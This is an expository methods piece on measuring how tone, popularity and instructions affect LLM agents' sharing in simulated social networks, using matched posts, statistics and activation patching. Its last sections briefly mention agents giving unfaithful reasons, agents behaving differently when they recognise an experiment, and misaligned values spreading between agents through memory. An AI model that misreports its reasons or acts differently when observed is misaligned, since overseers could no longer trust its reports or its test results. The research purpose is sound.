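Differences in sharing are hard to interpret when the posts are not matched. In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network and compared how agents responded to true and false news. Without fact-checking, agents running on GPT-4o shared the 450 true posts a total of 84 times (0.19 shares per post) and the 50 false posts twice (0.04 per post). The researchers suggest that models avoid doubtful claims, partly because of safety training. But the false posts came from a database of widespread misinformation, while the true ones were mostly popular,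 non-political news, so the agents may just have preferred the topics of the true posts. Matched posts would tell the same story, with one detail made false in one version.

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so the researchers might have a language model rewrite each post in a different tone. But the rewrite could also make the post longer or tidy its grammar. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding out what reward models (the models that score answers during training) respond to, addresses this with a second rewrite that reverses the first. Here, a model would rewrite a calm post as an alarmed one, then rewrite the result as a calm one. The researchers would compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so that any polishing the model tends to do when rewriting would affect both versions.

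Changing a post's tone always changes its wording too, so *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes testing whether an attribute has a larger effect than harmless rewording. Researchers would need some pairs, such as "Notice" and "Note", that differ in wording but hardly in tone. If these changed sharing as much as "Disaster" did, there would be no reason to think tone caused the effect. The wording of alarm should also vary across pairs, because if every alarmed post began with "Disaster", the study would measure the response to that one word.

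### Crossing tone with popularity and instructions

The researchers show each post with either 3 or 900 shares and give the agent one of two instructions. The neutral instruction says that the agent may share the post or do nothing, and the engagement-seeking one adds that it should try to attract as much engagement as possible. Crossing the two tones, two counts and two instructions gives eight conditions. Peng and colleagues crossed feed size with a stated norm in the same way, but here the researchers also set the share counts.

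A neutral instruction takes some care to write. The prompt in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* instructs agents to engage with posts they find relevant or interesting. It mentions that they can like, comment, repost or follow, but not that they can do nothing. An agent given this prompt might share just because it was told to engage. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has agents choose exactly one of POST, REPOST, REPLY and SILENT, so doing nothing is an option like any other. The illustration uses only "share" and "do nothing", labelled A and B. The researchers swap the labels in half of the queries because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

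The table shows invented sharing rates for one pair of posts.

| Instruction | Visible shares | Calm post | Alarmed post | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 900 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Engagement-seeking | 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Engagement-seeking | 900 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Under the neutral instruction, alarm adds 0.10 whether or not the post is already popular. Under the engagement-seeking instruction, it adds twice as much for a popular post as for an unpopular one. The average difference of about 0.16 doesn't describe any of the four situations well. Researchers who used only the engagement-seeking instruction would overstate how much alarm matters to an agent without that goal.

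### Many posts, not just many queries

Suppose the rates in the first row come from 200 queries for each post. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.043

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. Alarm probably makes the agent more likely to share this post, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

More queries would narrow the interval, but only for this pair. "Disaster" may seem apt for a security flaw and absurd for a change in a museum's opening hours, and no number of queries about the Tern library can reveal that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a test into variation between questions and variation between answers to the same question. Repeated queries reduce only the second. Applied to matched posts, his formula becomes

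standard error = √((V + W / K) / n)

where n is the number of pairs and K is the number of queries for each post. V is the variance of the true effect from pair to pair. W is the variance from sampling a single answer to each post, which at these rates is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. If the effect of alarm varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, V is 0.0225.

| Pairs | Queries for each post | Total queries | Standard error for posts in general |
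|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.151 |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.017 |

Spreading the original 400 queries over 40 pairs cuts the standard error by more than two thirds, while running ten times as many queries on a single pair hardly reduces it.

The analysis has to treat each pair as one unit. Treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related answers. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the answers were independent. If ten of the pairs concerned the same security flaw, the researchers would have to treat all ten as one group.

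With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the researchers can read the probability of "share" directly instead of sampling answers. This removes W as long as the model answers without reasoning first. With 200 pairs, eight conditions and both orders of the labels, they would need only 3,200 runs. Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute, because at sharing rates of 0.30 and 0.20 the more likely answer is "do nothing" for both posts. The agent would never share either one, and the measured effect of tone would be zero.

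*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further precautions. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions and should find no difference. The other is to decide in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, for example 0.03. A result of "no effect" then means the effect is probably below 0.03, and not merely that the study was too small to detect it. Researchers who test ten properties also need to correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

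### Where the tone enters the decision

To find out how tone affects the choice, the researchers look at the point where the model produces its answer. For every possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The decision comes down to one number:

D = score for "share" − score for "do nothing"

If these are the only two answers, the probability of sharing is 1 / (1 + e^−D). Suppose that for one pair, D is 1.2 with the alarmed post and −0.4 with the calm one. The probabilities of sharing are then 77% and 40%.

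Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which here has three steps:

1. Run the model on the "Disaster" post and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "Notice" post, but at one layer and one position in the text, substitute the saved activations.
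3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure D again.

If D rises from −0.4 to 0.8, the fraction recovered is

(0.8 − (−0.4)) / (1.2 − (−0.4)) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

The activations at that one place are enough to move the decision three quarters of the way from the calm post's score to the alarmed post's.

Patching some places gives a high fraction for trivial reasons. Patching the first word before the first layer turns "Notice" into "Disaster", and patching the last position after the last layer copies the finished answer, so both recover everything. The useful results come from patching places in between. If the fraction falls at the first word in the middle layers and rises at the end of the post, the model has moved information about the tone from one position to the other. The researchers can then patch single attention heads in those layers to find which ones moved it. Heimersheim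 and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces of the model and then moving to smaller ones.

They also prefer the difference in scores to the probability. Adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last word of the subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by score difference.

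### Patching in the other direction

The first patch tests whether a component is sufficient to change the decision. To test whether it is necessary, the researchers put the component's activations from the calm post into the run with the alarmed post. Suppose D then falls only from 1.2 to 0.9. The component seems to account for 1.2 points in the first test but only 0.3 in the second. One possible reason is that a second, backup component also registers alarm and keeps the score high when the first is replaced.

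Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two results differ by an interaction, the amount by which a component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

effect of removing = effect of adding + interaction

0.3 = 1.2 + (−0.9)

GPT-2 small showed almost the same pattern when completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Adding one attention head raised the score for the correct name by 2.58, the largest effect of any head added. Removing that head lowered the score by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth among the removals.

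Closely matched posts reduce this problem. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings from adding and from removing had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. "Disaster" and "Notice" are therefore a better pair for patching than two unrelated posts.

A one-word change reveals only the components that respond to that word. It misses those that work the same way for both posts, such as any that affect whether the model shares at all. Finding them would take other contrasts, for example the same post under the two instructions. The researchers could also set two cues against each other by comparing an alarmed post that has three shares with a calm one that has 900. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses patching in a similar way to study how models interpret code with competing cues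 to its meaning.

### Ruling out other explanations

A patch can appear to work by damaging the model. A damaged model may lose its preference between the two answers, which brings D to 0. In the example, a rise from −0.4 to 0 would count as a recovered fraction of 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25, even though the patch carried no information about tone. The researchers should check the two scores separately to see whether "share" went up or "do nothing" went down. They also need four controls.

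| Control | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Random directions: change the activations by the same amount in random directions | Random changes recover about as much as the patch |
| Unrelated decisions: apply the patch while the agent decides whether to rename a file | The agent becomes more likely to act there too |
| Reworded prompts: say "pass on" and "ignore" instead of "share" and "do nothing" | The effect disappears with the new words |
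| Held-out topics: choose the component using posts about software, then test it on health and sport | The effect appears only for software |

The last control, testing on new posts, matters most if the researchers picked pairs with unusually large effects or searched thousands of components for the best one. Some component will look important by chance, and only a test on new posts can show whether it really is. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts they tested.

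A component that passes demonstrably affects the decision, but researchers must still find out what it represents. It might respond to alarm, to bad news in general or to the presence of a warning label. Probes and steering can help distinguish these possibilities. Model size need not be an obstacle, because Fan and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter model using sparse autoencoders that another laboratory had already trained for one of its 80 layers.

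### From one decision to a working agent

An agent on a real network has a memory, sees many posts at once and may reason at length before it acts. Any of these could strengthen or weaken the effect of tone, or make tone irrelevant. If researchers add them to the experiment one at a time, they can tell which one caused a change.

To test memory, researchers could take an agent that has run for some weeks and restart it twice from the same saved state, as in Alisch and colleagues' memory transplants, once with the alarmed post in its feed and once with the calm one. Repeating this with many saved agents would show whether the effect holds across different histories. The agent's first decision after each restart is the cleanest measure because later ones also depend on how other agents reply.

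To test long feeds, the researchers could place the post at a random position among 30 others. They would have to record that position and whether the software shortened the feed before the model received it, since an agent can't respond to a post that was cut. *ODD+LLM* (2026), an audit of published agent simulations, found that only 2 of 22 descriptions fully specified the order and placement of items in the prompt, and 11 of 27 fully specified how the software shortened the prompt.

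When an agent reasons before it calls a tool, its decision no longer appears in a single token, so the researchers would have to go back to counting shares. They could still apply the patch while the model reads the post and check whether it changes the final action.

Real consequences are harder to arrange. An agent that recognises an experiment may behave differently, which is one of the concerns behind the PIMMUR principles. With the owners' consent, researchers could randomly assign harmless, accurate posts in the two tones to agents on a live site. If the effect there were about the same size as in the laboratory, that would be much better evidence than another simulation.

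Researchers can't patch a closed model because its developer keeps the weights private, but they can give it the same pairs. If alarm has its largest effects on the same pairs as in the open model, the two models respond to tone in a similar way. They might still do so through different computations, so this result wouldn't confirm the internal explanation for the closed model.

### Can agents' own reasons serve as evidence?

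Asking agents why they shared something would be much easier. Liu and colleagues collected such reasons in a separate MOSAIC simulation with 161 agents and 4,249 posts. The agents shared posts 1,382 times and gave reasons with a positive tone in 91.8% of these cases. The most common reason, given 46.3% of the time, was agreement with the post.

The researchers then looked at which posts and users attracted the most engagement. A post's topic did not predict its engagement (p = 0.84). None of eight persona attributes, such as age or political affiliation, differed significantly between the 50 most and 50 least popular users. The sentiment of posts matched that of the agents' reasoning only 21.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that popularity came from the feed, which favoured recent posts and followed accounts, and from agents copying those that acted before them. They conclude that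 the agents' stated reasons may not reveal what drove their decisions.

That is possible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The agents' reasons could all be true without any topic becoming more popular than the others, because each agent could share what it agreed with while different agents agreed with different posts. An agent can also approve of a grim report, so a mismatch in sentiment doesn't contradict its reason. The data include only nine recorded decisions to ignore a post, too few to show whether agents agreed less with the posts they passed over.

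MOSAIC compared 204 people with 204 agents that had matching profiles, showing both groups the same posts. The groups did not differ significantly in likes or comments per post, but people shared slightly more. Similar totals don't show that each person and the matching agent chose the same posts, let alone for the same reasons.

Matched posts can directly test the reasons an agent gives for sharing. If an agent says it shared the "Disaster" post because the matter was urgent, it should share the "Notice" version less often. If it cites agreement and never mentions tone, but sharing drops when the tone changes, its stated reason is at least incomplete. Researchers should ask for reasons only after the decision, since having to justify a choice may change it. When an agent reasons before acting, they can edit its reasoning, for example by deleting a sentence about urgency, and see whether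 the action changes.

Answers to questions can be unreliable in other ways. Papadopoulos and colleagues considered asking agents questions to find out which had adopted an idea, but found this measure noisy.

### Testing models before release

Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed that developers test how readily new models spread ideas. Testers would set up groups of agents that run businesses, review research, write software or use copies of social networks. During ordinary work, some agents would introduce an idea, a phrase or a political position, and the testers would record how far it spread. If falsehoods or antisocial ideas spread, the developer would treat the model as unsafe to deploy. An independent organisation could run the tests.

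Such tests are feasible, since Papadopoulos and colleagues have already run something similar. But a single score would be hard to interpret, because spread in their experiments depended heavily on the network and the persona file. A model could pass with the testers' settings and fail with an owner's, so testers would at least have to publish their settings and try several, including an empty persona file.

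Even if an idea fails to spread in 300 meetings, the true chance of transmission per meeting could still be about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which is enough for the idea to keep spreading if each carrier meets more than 100 others. A model could also get a perfect score by never passing anything on, but it would then be useless for relaying a security notice. The tests would therefore need to include true and useful messages as well as harmful ones, and someone would have to decide which disputed political ideas count as harmful.

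*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different objection. Many earlier decisions shape what an agent in long use keeps in its memory, and a test before release can't reproduce that cumulative selection. Redwood Research considers the spread of misaligned values between agents badly under-studied, so this is a reason not to rely on such tests alone. Developers could partly meet the objection by starting tests from the saved memories of agents that have run for months. But older models would have written those memories, and the new model may keep different things.
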